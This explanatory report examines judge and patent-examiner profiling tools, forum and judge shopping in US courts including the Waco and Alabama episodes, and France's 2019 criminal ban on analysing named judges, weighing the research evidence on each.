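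Lawyers can use a profile to tailor a brief to the judge. LawSites (2018) describes how to do this for a motion for summary judgment. The lawyer looks up the judge's past rulings on such motions, then finds the opinions the judge cites most often in them and the passages the judge relies on. The lawyer can then cite the same cases and passages in the brief.

Written opinions give an incomplete picture, however. Jimoh Ovbiagele, co-founder of the start-up Bench IQ, says in LawSites' *Bench IQ, AI Startup Led by Former ROSS Cofounder* (2025) that judges write them for only 3% of rulings. Bench IQ therefore also uses language models to find patterns in what judges say when they rule aloud. In SiliconANGLE's *Bench IQ raises $5.3M for AI-based judicial intelligence platform* (2025), Ovbiagele describes a company that needed a judge to approve an opt-out clause in its reorganisation plan. Its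 lawyers looked up what the judge had usually required in similar situations and based their argument on those requirements. This seems a mild form of tailoring, since the lawyers learned which questions they had to answer.

Finally, the lawyer can rehearse. Artificial Lawyer's *Pick Your AI Judges, Give Them a Spin* (2026) describes BenchSim, a product that reads the briefs, conducts a mock hearing with a "hot", "quiet" or "neutral" judge, and scores the lawyer's performance out of 100. These are general temperaments, so the practice may help with nerves and weak points but doesn't prepare the lawyer for a particular judge.

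### How many lawyers use these tools

Lex Machina surveyed 207 people at American law firms in 2026. LexisNexis reports the results by size of firm:

| | Firms with more than 50 lawyers | Firms with 50 or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Have used analytics in litigation | 86% | 44% |
| Say clients expect it | 88% | 55% |
| Agree that analytics add value to their practice | 100% | 100% |

Adam Masarek of Lex Machina told the Daily Journal that 38% of respondents to the company's first survey, in 2018, used analytics day to day, and that the figure has generally been between 60% and 70% in recent years.

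All of the small-firm respondents agreed that analytics add value to their practice, though more than half had not reported using them. That suggests the survey reached people who already liked the idea, so the unanimous answer is hard to take at face value. The 86% figure also doesn't measure how many lawyers tailor briefs to a judge, because respondents also use analytics to study opposing lawyers and estimate damages. The leading business use at firms of every size is winning clients.

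### How an application reaches a patent examiner

Patent applicants have more chances to adapt to their examiner than most litigants have to adapt to their judge, because examination is a negotiation that can last for years. An application describes an invention and makes claims, which define what the patent would cover. The examiner searches earlier patents and publications (the prior art) and decides whether the claimed invention is new and not obvious. The examiner usually rejects the application at first, and the applicant then narrows the claims or argues back. Lemley and Sampat (2012), in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, found that 82% of the successful applications they studied had been rejected at least once. They put the average examination at three to four years, during which the examiner spends about 18 hours on the file.

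The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) used to send each application to an art unit, a small group of examiners working on one technology, where a supervisor picked the examiner. Lemley and Sampat interviewed about two dozen current and former examiners and supervisors to find out how supervisors chose. Most used the last digit of the application's serial number. A minority gave the oldest waiting application to the next examiner who finished a case.

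Software now chooses the examiner for ordinary inventions. According to USPTO's *Routing and Docketing of Applications*, it compares the classification codes for the claimed technology with each examiner's fields, and accounts for backlogs and the examiner's workload. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reports that USPTO paused the switch to software in August 2022, after some examiners said they were getting applications they weren't qualified to examine.

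The USPTO therefore profiles its own examiners. In Managing IP's *USPTO patent boss lays out big changes to exam times and routing*, the office's patent chief describes building a "technological profile for every examiner" from past cases. This profile covers the technologies examiners know, but applicants want to know how examiners decide cases.

### Why some examiners grant more than others

Cockburn, Kortum and Stern (2003), in *Are All Patent Examiners Equal?*, interviewed examiners and patent lawyers and concluded that "there may be as many patent offices as patent examiners". They then took 182 patents whose validity an appeals court had ruled on, and collected the roughly 298,000 patents issued by the same 196 examiners. The examiner's identity mattered less than the quotation suggests, explaining 12% of the variation in how often later patents cited a patent, 8% in approval time and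 3% in the number of claims. Because they looked only at issued patents, they could not compare how often examiners turned applications down.

Lemley and Sampat followed nearly 10,000 applications from January 2001, including those that failed. Within the same art unit, examiners with less than two years' experience granted about 66% of applications, and those with eight years or more granted about 11 percentage points more. The experienced examiners also cited fewer earlier patents. About 24% of the patents they granted had gone through without a rejection, compared with about 11% for the newest examiners.

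To check whether experienced examiners simply got better applications, Lemley and Sampat looked at 2,761 applications that firms had also filed at the European Patent Office. Experienced American examiners were more likely than inexperienced ones to grant applications the European office had refused, but experience made no significant difference for applications it had granted. The choice of examiner seems to matter most for doubtful inventions, much as the legal realists would have expected. The experienced examiners weren't necessarily wrong, since the European office may make mistakes too.

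Experience itself may not be the cause. For example, strict examiners might leave the patent office early in their careers. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications*, addressed this by following individual examiners through their promotions, using data on 1.4 million applications. A promotion cuts the hours the office allows for each application. In artificial intelligence, a junior examiner (GS-7) gets 45.1 hours and a senior examiner (GS-14) gets 23.4. For compound tools, the figures are 19.7 and 10.2.

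As the hours halved, examiners' grant rates rose by as much as 9 to 19 percentage points. Examiners searched less and made fewer obviousness objections, which take the longest to write. The law presumes that an application qualifies, so an examiner who runs out of time to build a case against it has to grant the patent. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving everyone a junior examiner's hours would lower the office's overall grant rate by about 14 percentage points. But when they separated experience from promotion, they found that grant rates fell the longer an examiner stayed at one grade.

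Part of what looks like an examiner's personality is therefore workload, so a strict record may stop being a good guide for applicants once the examiner is promoted. Frakes and Wasserman's *Knowledge Spillovers and Learning in the Workplace* also found that new examiners pick up the granting style of their colleagues. When the peer group's grant rate is one standard deviation higher, an examiner's own rate in the first two years is about 0.15 standard deviations higher. This influence is modest, but it makes the art unit's average a sensible starting estimate for an examiner with no record.

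Comparisons between examiners are also hard to interpret because examiners handle different kinds of applications. Righi and Simcoe (2018), in *Patent Examiner Specialization*, tested 2.7 million applications and rejected the idea that art units assign them at random. Examiners specialise, and the more specialised ones grant less. They may find relevant prior art more easily, or the technologies they review may be harder to patent. Righi and Simcoe found no evidence that particular examiners get the broadest or most important applications, so the differences between examiners are probably not due only to the applications they receive.

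### What the examiner's score recommends

LexisNexis also sells PatentAdvisor, which scores examiners. According to LexisNexis' *ETA Metric*, the score starts as the number of office actions (letters in which an examiner raises objections) divided by the number of allowances. A proprietary formula then adjusts it for pending cases, length of service and other factors. Before adjustment, an examiner with 300 office actions would score 2 with 150 allowances and 7.5 with 40.

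| Colour | Score | What LexisNexis advises |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.1 to 2.5 | Don't amend aggressively; consider an interview |
| Yellow | 2.6 to 5.9 | Check which approaches have worked with this examiner |
| Red | 6 or more | Consider abandoning, amending aggressively or appealing early |

LexisNexis argues that this score predicts better than an allowance rate, which counts abandoned applications against examiners even when the applicant gave up for unrelated reasons. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that the score predicts better. The company also describes the categories inconsistently. On its support page, green examiners grant over 150 applications a year, but in its *Anticipate Examiner Behavior for Better Prosecution Outcomes*, the threshold is 50.

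The law firm Fredrikson describes data on what each examiner did after past interviews (conversations with the examiner about an application), such as allowing the application or rejecting it again. After a second rejection, the applicant can appeal to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board or file a request for continued examination, which reopens the case before the same examiner. LexisNexis' *Quick Start Guide* suggests checking how often applicants appeal an examiner's decisions and how often they win.

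An early appeal against a red examiner moves the decision to somebody else, so it is a way of selecting the decision-maker after the application has been assigned. The advice about green examiners is aimed at keeping broader claims, which the applicant can do because such an examiner will probably allow the application anyway. Breadth can matter as much as the grant itself. Feng and Jaravel suggest in *Crafting IP* that examiners influence a patent's value mainly through how they craft it.

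Frakes and Wasserman's findings make that advice look worse. LexisNexis describes the examiners it labels green as having lots of experience, and senior examiners get about half as much time per file as junior ones. Applicants who follow the advice will bring some of their broadest claims to the examiners with the least time to check them.

### Steering an application to a lenient examiner

Applicants can't choose their examiner, but they can try to influence the assignment. LexisNexis (2019) launched a set of examiner analytics with a promise to improve customers' chances of "winning" the examiner lottery.

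*Can firms avoid tough patent examiners through examiner-shopping?* (Barber and Diestre, 2022) studies one way firms could steer an application to a lenient examiner. Applicants must disclose the prior art they know of that bears on their invention. They can submit one list before the patent office picks an examiner and more lists afterwards. Barber and Diestre argue that the citations in the first list influence the choice, presumably because a cited patent points to the examiner who handled it. A firm that wants a lenient examiner would therefore use the first list to cite patents that examiner handled, and wait until an examiner is assigned before citing patents handled by tough ones.

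They found this pattern in 9,763 applications from 2000 to 2006. It appeared among the firms with the most to gain, which were developing strategically important technology in fields crowded with other companies' patents. It appeared mainly where lawsuits were rare. The abstract gives no effect size for the timing of citations or for any rise in the chance of getting a patent. The pattern is good evidence that some firms try to avoid tough examiners, but weaker evidence that they succeed.

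Lawsuits matter because, according to Barber and Diestre, lenient examiners usually grant weaker patents, which courts are more likely to strike down. The law firm Baker Botts found that courts ruled about 60% of litigated patents infringed, however tough the examiner had been. The two findings are compatible, because infringement depends on whether a competitor's product falls within the claims, and a patent that claims too much can be easy to infringe.

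The citation tactic may work less well now. The USPTO's list of factors for automated routing includes classification codes, which depend on what the applicant claims, but not citations. Advice to applicants has also shifted toward drafting. Law360's *6 Ways to Guide Applications Under New Patent Classification* recommends careful drafting to reach a particular art unit, and LexisNexis' *CPC Classification* promotes reports that help applicants draft for a "favorable tech center group". Drafting is a cruder way to select an examiner, because it targets a group of examiners and may require the applicant to claim something different.

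### Does acting on a profile win cases?

A profile can predict a judge well and still be useless for persuading that judge. LexisNexis advertises *Judge Language Analytics* as a source of language "proven to persuade your judge", but a phrase can appear often in a judge's opinions without having persuaded the judge. Many judges recite the same sentence about the standard for summary judgment whether they grant or deny the motion. Copying it into a brief would make the brief sound familiar, but not necessarily convincing.

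Comparing the win rates of lawyers who use analytics with those of lawyers who don't also wouldn't show whether the tools help, because large firms use them more and tend to have richer clients and more staff. Interview statistics have a similar flaw. If applicants mostly ask for interviews when they are close to agreement with the examiner, allowances will often follow interviews that changed nothing.

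A randomised trial would avoid both problems. A large firm could randomly choose which motions its lawyers prepare with a profile of the judge, then compare how often judges grant the motions in each group. If the success rate without a profile is 50%, about 170 motions per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 15 percentage points, the tailoring gain in the two-judge example. Detecting a gain of 5 points with the same probability would take about 1,600 motions per group.

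No such trial appears to have been published. Ovbiagele told SiliconANGLE about the reorganisation plan but gave no figures on what customers get for their money. Haas, who uses analytics throughout his cases, told the Daily Journal that they can reassure a client that a motion is worth filing but never dictate strategy. The case for selection is better, at least for patents, because examiners in the same art unit grant at different rates, and Lemley and Sampat still found those differences after their checks. An applicant who could get a more lenient examiner would probably benefit. For tailoring, there is a plausible mechanism and testimony from satisfied users, but no measurement of its effect.

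Even if tailoring works, the advantage in court may largely cancel out once both sides have the same profile and can adapt to the judge, though both clients will still be paying for the profile.

### Is it fair?

The usual defence of profiling is that good advocates have always studied their audience. A LexisNexis-sponsored piece in Above the Law points out that some lawyers could already ask a colleague who had appeared before the judge many times or had clerked for them. Software makes some of that knowledge available to people without those connections. LexisNexis also argues that analytics let a solo lawyer study a judge without a large staff.

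This is a good argument against going back to gossip among insiders. It is less clear whether the tools have narrowed the gap. Lex Machina's own survey found that use was almost twice as common at large firms as at small ones. Bench IQ does not disclose its prices, and its customers include four of the five top-ranked American firms. A subscription also costs less per case for frequent litigants than for someone with a single lawsuit. But nobody seems to have measured how unequal knowledge of judges was before these tools existed, so the gap may still be smaller than it used to be.

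LexisNexis offers free examiner statistics through a browser extension that works inside the patent office's website. But if an inventor can't afford an appeal, learning that the examiner is rated red tells them little more than that the odds of getting a patent are poor.

The other objection is that tailoring rewards arguments for suiting the judge or examiner rather than for their merit. This objection seems stronger for patents than for lawsuits. In court, the opposing lawyer can limit the damage by showing the judge what a tailored brief leaves out. During patent examination, the applicant usually deals with the examiner alone. If a profile helps the applicant keep a claim that is too broad, that claim harms competitors and customers who took no part in the negotiation.

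## Does profiling make forum shopping worse?

A profile is most useful to someone who can still choose the judge. Patent applicants can influence the choice of examiner only slightly, if at all, but American plaintiffs often decide which court hears a case, and sometimes which judge. Lawyers were choosing courts and judges long before analytics existed, and even in the best-known recent episodes they relied on reputation. Profiling could still make forum shopping worse, but most of the evidence is about the choice of judge rather than the effect of profiling software.

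### How a plaintiff reaches a chosen judge

Venue rules determine which courts may hear a suit, and often allow several. For example, someone suing a group of Alabama officials can generally file in any of the state's three federal districts where one of them resides. Many districts are split into divisions, each with its own courthouse. As Patently-O's *The Judicial Conference and Its Random Assignment "Policy"* (2024) explains, many divisions have a single judge who hears all or nearly all the cases, so anyone who files there knows in advance which judge to expect.

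Where courts do assign cases at random, a plaintiff can try to get a different judge by dropping a suit and filing it again. Federal rules let plaintiffs do this without the court's permission if the defendant has not yet answered the suit. *Boe v. Marshall* (2025), an order from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama punishing lawyers for judge shopping, lists cruder versions. In one, a lawyer filed 13 similar suits and dismissed all but one to select the judge. In a court that assigns each case to one of 12 judges with equal probability, 13 suits would give a 68% chance of reaching a particular judge at least once.

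Suppose District X has two judges, one who grants 80% of a certain kind of request and one who grants 20%. In District Y, both judges grant 55%.

| What the plaintiff can do | Best choice | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the judge | The lenient judge in X | 80% |
| Pick the district, then accept a random judge | Y | 55% |
| Pick the district, and refile once after a bad draw | X | 65% |

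Random assignment within each district cuts the plaintiff's best chance from 80% to 55%. Refiling raises it to 65%, because the plaintiff keeps the lenient judge half the time and otherwise gets a second draw, which gives a 50% chance. But refiling helps only a plaintiff who can tell the two judges apart, either from a profile or from reputations accurate enough to serve the same purpose.

### The Waco experiment

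Alan Albright, a former patent litigator, became the only federal judge in Waco, Texas, in September 2018. He adopted rules meant to bring patent cases to trial quickly and encouraged patent owners to file in his court. According to the law firm Goodwin (2022), the Western District of Texas, which includes Waco, received 3% of the country's patent suits in 2018 and 24% in 2021. Albright alone received 23% of the national total in 2021.

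Consumer Finance Monitor's *Judicial Conference Issues Policy Regarding Random Assignment of Judges* (2024) reports that Senators Thom Tillis and Patrick Leahy expressed concern about this and that Chief Justice John Roberts called for a study of how courts assign cases. On 25 July 2022 the district's chief judge, Orlando Garcia, ordered that new Waco patent suits be randomly assigned among 12 judges, including Albright. Albright kept his existing cases, which were 866 of the district's 906 open patent cases, according to Winston & Strawn's *New Policy Impacts Patent Case Assignments Filed in Waco* (2022).

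The order was a natural experiment, an outside change that lets researchers compare behaviour before and after. It cut a Waco plaintiff's chance of getting Albright from near certainty to about one in twelve, while patent law and the venue rules stayed the same. If plaintiffs had chosen Waco mainly for some other reason, they should have kept filing there.

Many plaintiffs stopped filing in Waco after the 2022 order to assign its patent cases at random. Curriden (2022), in *Patent Lawyers*, counts 501 patent suits in Waco in the first half of 2022. The whole Western District received 531 in all of 2025, according to The Global Legal Post's *US district court patent filings hit 10-year high in 2025*. The fall took time, and five months after the order the district was still the busiest in the country for patents, as Bloomberg Law's *West Texas Still Tops Patent Venues, Even After Cases Randomized*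 (2022) reported. Unified Patents' *Patent Dispute Report* ranks it fourth in 2024 and second in 2025, with 11.5% of filings.

But plaintiffs moved to another federal court in Texas, the Eastern District, as Bloomberg Law's *Patent Cases Clog Texas Federal Court as Certainty Search Shifts* (2026) describes. That court received 1,245 patent suits in 2025, nearly double the number two years earlier, according to the law firm Finnegan. RPX's *Judge Gilstrap Was Still on Top in 2025* (2026) reports that one of its judges, Rodney Gilstrap, received 19% of all new American patent suits that year. That is not far below Albright's 23% in 2021. Random assignment in one district seems to have moved much of the concentration to a judge in another.

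Patent filings had also shifted a few years earlier, after the Supreme Court's 2017 decision in *TC Heartland* made it harder to sue companies for infringement away from home. Finnegan says the Eastern District's share of patent cases fell from more than 40% to 10% within a few years. An analysis on JD Supra gives a smaller drop, from 28% to 13%, and finds that filings in Delaware and Northern California nearly doubled as a share of the total. Waco's rise began in 2018.

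The Waco experiment has flaws. Plaintiffs who could no longer count on getting Albright also lost his procedures, so we can't tell from the fall in filings whether they had valued him or the procedures more. A case filed in Waco could also now end up in Midland or San Antonio, which might matter to plaintiffs. And some plaintiffs still got Albright. LexisNexis' *High Volume Plaintiffs Turning Away from the Western District of Texas* describes a group of 13 cases filed in the district in the first half of 2024, 11 of which went to him. If the cases had been divided evenly among 12 judges, he would have had about one. Perhaps some went to him because they were related to earlier suits in his court.

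Albright moved to the Austin division in early 2025, and RPX ranks him tied for third among the country's judges for new patent cases that year. The Western District's partial recovery in 2025 is therefore hard to interpret, because he may have been the reason for it. He has since joined the law firm A&O Shearman, according to ip fray (2026). If the district's share now falls back towards 3%, that will be better evidence that plaintiffs chose the district because of him than any evidence from the 2022 order.

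### Judges who compete for cases

The selection gain defined earlier treats each judge's habits as fixed. *Forum Selling* (Klerman and Reilly, 2016) argues that forum shopping can change those habits. Some judges want more cases, for prestige, to benefit the local area or to help with re-election. Because plaintiffs choose the court, these judges have a reason to make the law friendlier to plaintiffs. A few such judges are enough to have a large effect, since they will attract a disproportionate share of the cases.

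If ten courts each decide for the plaintiff half the time, a plaintiff gains nothing by choosing among them. If one court then raises its rate to 60% to attract business, the average across the ten courts rises by only 1 point. But every plaintiff with a free choice will sue in that court, so those plaintiffs' chance of winning rises by 10 points.

Klerman and Reilly's main example is the Eastern District of Texas before *TC Heartland*. They argue that judges there attracted patent owners by distorting the rules on matters such as case assignment, discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial) and joinder (suing several defendants together). *Forum Selling Abroad* finds similar behaviour in Germany, where patent and press-law judges seem to compete for litigation mostly through procedural rulings, which appeal courts are less likely to review. Court administrators also take part in this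 competition by controlling judges' careers and creating specialised chambers.

Procedure can also attract plaintiffs without making them win more often. A lawyer quoted in The Texas Lawbook defended Albright by citing figures from the data company Docket Navigator, which showed that he ruled for defendants in at least 81% of the patent cases he decided on the merits, slightly more than the national average. This is weaker evidence against a simple charge of bias than it seems, because the figures leave out settled cases, and an early trial date can push a defendant into a more generous settlement. A court that plaintiffs like may also attract weaker claims, which then lose. A lawyer who looked only at win rates would have told patent owners to avoid Albright, even though hundreds of them were trying to get their cases before him.

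The judge may have good motives. Albright, for example, may well have thought that quick trials served everyone. IPWatchdog's *As Judge Albright Prepares to Leave the Bench* (2026) quotes a Waco lawyer who credits him with working effectively with all parties. But the number of cases eventually slowed him down. By September 2025 he had 446 undecided motions, nearly twice as many as any other district judge in Texas, Louisiana or Mississippi, according to Bloomberg Law's *Albright Leaves Hundreds of Cases for Busy Colleagues to Finish* (2026). He also had 70% of the district's civil cases that were at least three years old.

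### Suits against federal policy

Single-judge divisions matter even more when a suit challenges a government policy, because one judge may be able to block it for the whole country. Patently-O reports that Republican state attorneys general have used such divisions in Texas to challenge federal actions on abortion, gun control and immigration. Private groups have done so too. In 2022, doctors opposed to abortion sued over the abortion pill mifepristone in Amarillo, where Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk heard nearly all civil cases. In 2023, he ordered the pill's federal approval suspended. The Supreme Court ended that challenge in 2024 because the doctors had no standing, meaning they had not shown the kind of personal injury that entitles someone to sue.

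In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, which sets policy for the federal courts, tried to close this route by asking district courts to assign certain civil suits at random across the whole district. The policy covers suits that seek to block or compel state or federal action. According to U.S. Courts, the committee that proposed it reasoned that having a courthouse nearby matters less when a ruling may affect an entire state or the country. The Conference's *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in District Courts* also suggests that the judge in a single-judge division share cases with judges elsewhere.

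Courts are free to ignore the policy. In its covering memo, the Conference told judges not to read it as impairing their authority or discretion. The Northern District of Texas, which includes Amarillo, soon declined to follow it. Its chief judge, David Godbey, wrote to Senator Chuck Schumer that the consensus among its judges was to make no change. The policy also leaves out some of the cases in which forum shopping occurs. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary Issues Guidance to Courts on New Judge Shopping Policy* (2024), critics objected that it seemed to exclude patent and bankruptcy cases. Nor would the policy have required the Waco order.

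In April 2024 Schumer introduced a bill on random assignment, and Senator Mitch McConnell introduced a rival one to limit the reach of a single judge's injunction. Congress passed neither before its term ended. The Supreme Court then came close to what McConnell wanted in *Trump v. CASA* (2025), when it held that federal judges probably lack the power to issue injunctions that go further than the plaintiffs need. That makes a sympathetic judge less useful to a litigant who wants to stop a policy everywhere, although class actions can still produce broad orders.

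### The Alabama lawyers

Most of these plaintiffs broke no rule. But judges in Alabama punished lawyers for trying to avoid a particular judge, and the dispute shows how hard it is to say which choices are legitimate.

On 8 April 2022, Alabama's governor signed a law making it a crime to treat transgender minors with puberty blockers or hormones. One team of lawyers sued that day in the state's Northern District. A second team sued three days later in the Middle District and marked its case as related to an earlier one before Judge Myron Thompson, who had ruled for transgender plaintiffs. Carl Charles, a lawyer on the second team, called Thompson's chambers before the court had assigned a judge.

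The plan failed. The Middle District sent the second case to the Northern District, where a random draw gave it to Judge Liles Burke. Judge Annemarie Axon, who was in the middle of a criminal trial, transferred the first case to Burke too, for efficiency. Within two hours both teams had dismissed their suits. The first team then found new plaintiffs and sued in the Middle District, but the new case also ended up with Burke.

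The lawyers had profiled the judges without software. Melody Eagan, a local lawyer on the first team, shared her impressions of the Northern District's judges with the second team. She liked Axon partly because Axon, as a mother, might sympathise with parents' right to make medical decisions. She ranked Burke near the bottom because he had held elected office in Alabama, which suggested to her that he was socially conservative. The lawyers rated their chances before him as "slim to none", but he granted the injunction they wanted.

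One ruling doesn't prove the estimate wrong, since a judge who grants only a fifth of such requests will still grant some. But Eagan was guessing from Burke's biography, and she testified that she didn't know his views on the issues.

A panel of three judges opened an inquiry, *In re Vague*, and in October 2023 found that eleven lawyers had committed misconduct by judge shopping. In February 2025 Burke sanctioned three people. He reprimanded Eagan and her colleague Jeffrey Doss for trying to manipulate the assignment of cases, removed them from the litigation and referred them to the state bar. He reprimanded Charles and fined him $5,000 for false statements to the panel about the phone call, not for judge shopping.

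Burke's order distinguishes forum shopping, which it describes as looking to laws and juries, from judge shopping, which looks to judges, and treats only the second as illicit. But it also accepts that a plaintiff may choose a district before filing because of the judges who sit there. The distinction therefore seems to depend on timing. A lawyer may file in a single-judge division and be certain of the judge, but may not reject a judge after the court has assigned one. This rule is a workable way to protect random assignment, but it does little for a defendant whose opponent avoided random assignment by filing in a single-judge division.

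The lawyers have appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Alabama. They say they only wanted a randomly assigned judge, according to *Judge-Shopping Sanctions Order Must Stand, 11th Circ. Told* (Boysen, 2025). That argument is somewhat persuasive for the first team, whose case reached Burke by transfer. *Law Profs Urge 11th Circ. To Toss Judge-Shopping Sanctions* (Arnold, 2025) reports that seven law professors support the appeal, arguing that federal law does not forbid judge shopping and that the sanctions may deter lawyers from taking such cases for free. The Alabama judges have defended the process and the result. Law360's *Carl Charles, et al v. Attorney General, State of Alabama, et al* follows the appeal up to a brief of 30 January 2026 and lists no ruling.

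The Charles case went further when federal prosecutors charged him in August 2025 with making a false statement. Raymond, reporting for Reuters, called this a rare prosecution connected with a practice common among both liberal and conservative litigants. Arnold (2026), in *Ala. Judge Shopping Case Dismissed, But Docs Sealed For Year*, reports that a court dismissed the indictment in June 2026 and sealed the related motion for a year.

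### Should plaintiffs be able to choose?

American law deliberately gives plaintiffs some choice, including between state and federal courts. Burke's own order quotes an appeals court that called forum shopping "as American as the Constitution". A lawyer who could lawfully file in a court that was better for the client but didn't would serve the client badly. Choice can also put a case before a judge who understands it. After the Waco order, two of the first four patent suits went to Judge Alia Moses, and Lex Machina's *Is this the end for Judge Alan Albright's dominance* notes that these were her first in nearly 20 years on the bench.

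The obvious objection to forum shopping is that only the plaintiff chooses. A defendant has as much interest in a fair judge, but a court that competes for plaintiffs has no matching reason to please defendants. Burke adds that judge shopping damages public confidence and wastes the courts' time. He overstates his case when he argues that anyone who does it must assume that judges are unfaithful to their oaths, because two honest judges can disagree about a doubtful case.

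The best argument for letting plaintiffs choose their judge is expertise, but a district could also provide that by assigning patent suits at random among several judges who have experience with them. No single judge could then gain by inviting plaintiffs. Districts could still compete with each other, as was clear when many of Waco's plaintiffs moved east.

### What software could add

None of these episodes depended on analytics. Albright advertised his court himself, and Eagan drew on local knowledge and guesswork. Klerman and Reilly's case studies include early modern England, where judges competed for cases long before databases existed. The plaintiffs needed a way to get their cases before the judge. The evidence that venue rules and single-judge divisions are to blame is much stronger than the evidence that software is.

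Analytics could still make forum shopping worse where reputation is a poor guide. Patent lawyers already knew of Albright, but few lawyers know the habits of hundreds of ordinary judges, and a tool can rank them in minutes. Outsiders would gain most. The second Alabama team, for example, had to ask Eagan about judges it didn't know, and it had very little time to decide whether to dismiss. Published figures might also strengthen forum selling, because a judge who wanted more cases could attract them without giving speeches.

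Profiling could also reduce forum shopping. If the data show that a feared judge rules much like other judges, lawyers have less reason to avoid that judge.

Vendors add courts to their databases at different times, so researchers could compare filings in courts that a vendor has just added with filings in similar courts that it hasn't reached yet. If plaintiffs choose judges mainly by reputation, adding a court should change little, and plaintiffs should keep crowding into a few famous courtrooms. If analytics influences their choices, filings should shift towards favourable but little-known judges soon after those judges' records become searchable, and firms that subscribe should move first.

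In courts that assign every case at random, plaintiffs can't act on a profile before they file, so researchers should look at early dismissals instead. If plaintiffs began dropping and refiling more suits after drawing an unfavourable judge, but only once a vendor had begun profiling that court's judges, the software would be the likely cause. Nobody seems to have published either comparison.

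## Why did France make judge profiling a crime, and what followed?

American courts try to limit judge shopping by controlling how cases reach judges, while France banned the profiles themselves. Since March 2019, anyone who uses French judges' names to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how they work has risked up to five years in prison. In *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (Verfassungsblog, 2019), Malcolm Langford and Mikael Rask Madsen call France the first country to explicitly ban research on individual judges' behaviour.

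The ban grew out of a plan to make the courts more open. A law of 7 October 2016 required courts to publish their rulings online for free. The government then had to decide which names to leave in them.

### SupraLegem and the judges' unions

In the same year Michaël Benesty, a tax lawyer and machine-learning expert, built the website SupraLegem with Anthony Sypniewski. Benesty, writing as pommedeterresautee in *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, describes it as a side project for tax work. It tagged each ruling with the court, the panel, the topic and the winner, so that a lawyer could search for decisions that reached the same result. He insists they weren't trying to score judges.

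But the site made it easy to compare them. According to Langford and Madsen, Benesty also published the analysis that found wide gaps between judges in asylum cases. They find the evidence of bias compelling because the sample was large and the courts distributed cases at random, though they give no figures. Differences in the types of cases may explain part of the gap, since the administrative judges' union described the rulings as decisions in the law on foreigners, which also covers residence permits and deportation orders.

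Judges had ignored the analysis when Benesty sent it to them in advance, but they reacted quickly to the website. They flooded him with emails, and their union published critical articles. Much of the press took their side and compared the non-profit site to Uber.

In 2017 the Ministry of Justice asked a mission led by Loïc Cadiet, a law professor, to prepare the rules for publishing rulings. The mission heard four unions of magistrates (in France, both judges and prosecutors), which disagreed about whether published rulings should include magistrates' names. According to Benesty's account of the hearings, the Union syndicale des magistrats warned that statistics on named judges would let the media and court managers put pressure on them, and might affect their careers. One of the two unions of administrative judges wanted courts to remove the names altogether. The other feared that people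 would label judges as for or against foreigners and use the labels to demand that a judge step aside. The Syndicat de la magistrature, a smaller union, opposed removing names on principle, saying that magistrates should not hide.

*L’open data des décisions de justice* (Ministère de la Justice, 2017), the mission's report, treated profiling judges as a central danger and mentioned SupraLegem in a footnote. Benesty had told the mission that judges' names added nothing to the kind of analysis he did. That is plausible for a search tool but less true of forecasting, where Zambrano later found that a model of the individual judge predicts slightly better than a general one.

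When Parliament took up the question in 2018, it could remove judges' names, publish them without conditions, or publish them and restrict their use. One amendment published by the Assemblée nationale proposed hiding a judge's identity only where publishing it would threaten someone's safety or privacy. According to another text from the Assemblée nationale, judges rule in the name of the French people and so cannot invoke privacy when they give a decision.

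Terlier, Forteza and colleagues (2018), from the governing party, accepted in *Amendement no 1425* that judges' names would normally stay visible, but proposed to make certain uses of them a crime. They wanted to stop people from saying that one judge is harsher than another, or sides more often with women than with men. The Assembly adopted the amendment, and the ban became part of Article 33 of the justice reform law of 23 March 2019.

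### What the law forbids

Article 33 added the same prohibition to the code for the administrative courts and the code for the civil and criminal courts. Nobody may reuse the identity data of magistrates or court clerks with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their actual or supposed professional practices.

Identity data mainly means names. A table of how often each appeal court awards damages doesn't use names, so it should be lawful, but a table of how often each judge awards them is the standard example of what the law forbids. In a small court where one judge hears every family case, the two tables would contain the same numbers. The court's table would still not reuse anyone's name, which suggests it would be lawful even though everyone in town could tell which judge it described.

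In French law on public information, "reuse" means using information for something other than the public task for which an authority produced it. A lawyer who remembers that a judge dislikes late filings is relying on experience, not on reused data, but would probably break the law by downloading the judge's rulings and counting how often late filings failed.

The phrase "purpose or effect" widens the ban considerably. If the ban covered only purpose, SupraLegem might have escaped it, since its creators say they built the site for tax research. But the site also had the effect of letting people compare judges. Banning an effect is hard to reconcile with French criminal law, which generally requires intent for an offence this serious. A court might resolve this by convicting only people who knew what their tool would reveal.

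The four verbs overlap, and "analysing" is the broadest. Read literally, it could cover an academic article about how one judge's reasoning developed over a career. The word "supposed" means that a profile of a judge's practices is illegal whether or not it is accurate.

The penalties come from Article 226-18 of the Penal Code, which punishes the unlawful collection of personal data with up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. Under the general rule for companies, the maximum fine is five times that amount, or €1.5 million. Data-protection law can add further sanctions.

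Lawyers can still read rulings with the judge's name on them, cite them and copy their reasoning. Companies can still sell forecasts based on the court, the type of claim and the facts. The ban doesn't cover the profiling of lawyers, so anyone can compare their success rates, subject to data-protection law.

No prosecution under the ban appears to have become public, and it is hard to tell why. The threat of prison may have deterred everyone, prosecutors may have had no interest, or people may be profiling judges privately.

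Zambrano, working under the ban, gave judges pseudonyms such as "Orillon," so readers learn that some judges are more predictable than others but not who they are.

It is uncertain whether this satisfies the law. Somebody has to use the real names at least once to group each judge's rulings, and does so in order to predict that judge's decisions. The judges can also still be identified. The glossary in Ministère de la Justice's *Rapport sur l’évolution de l’open data des décisions de justice* (2025) defines anonymisation as irreversible, while pseudonymisation can be undone with additional information. Zambrano reports where the judges worked and how many rulings each gave, so a reader with the original judgments could probably identify some of the judges. Zambrano's best defence is that a profile of "Orillon" gives no one a practical way to put pressure on the judge or choose a court, the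 harms the ban's supporters wanted to prevent.

### What the Constitutional Council decided

A group of deputies challenged the ban before it took effect, relying on equality before the law and the right to a fair trial. They argued that judges' names would help people understand how courts apply the law, and that this would make litigants more equal. The Conseil constitutionnel, which can review laws before the president signs them, rejected the challenge in decision 2019-778 DC of 21 March 2019.

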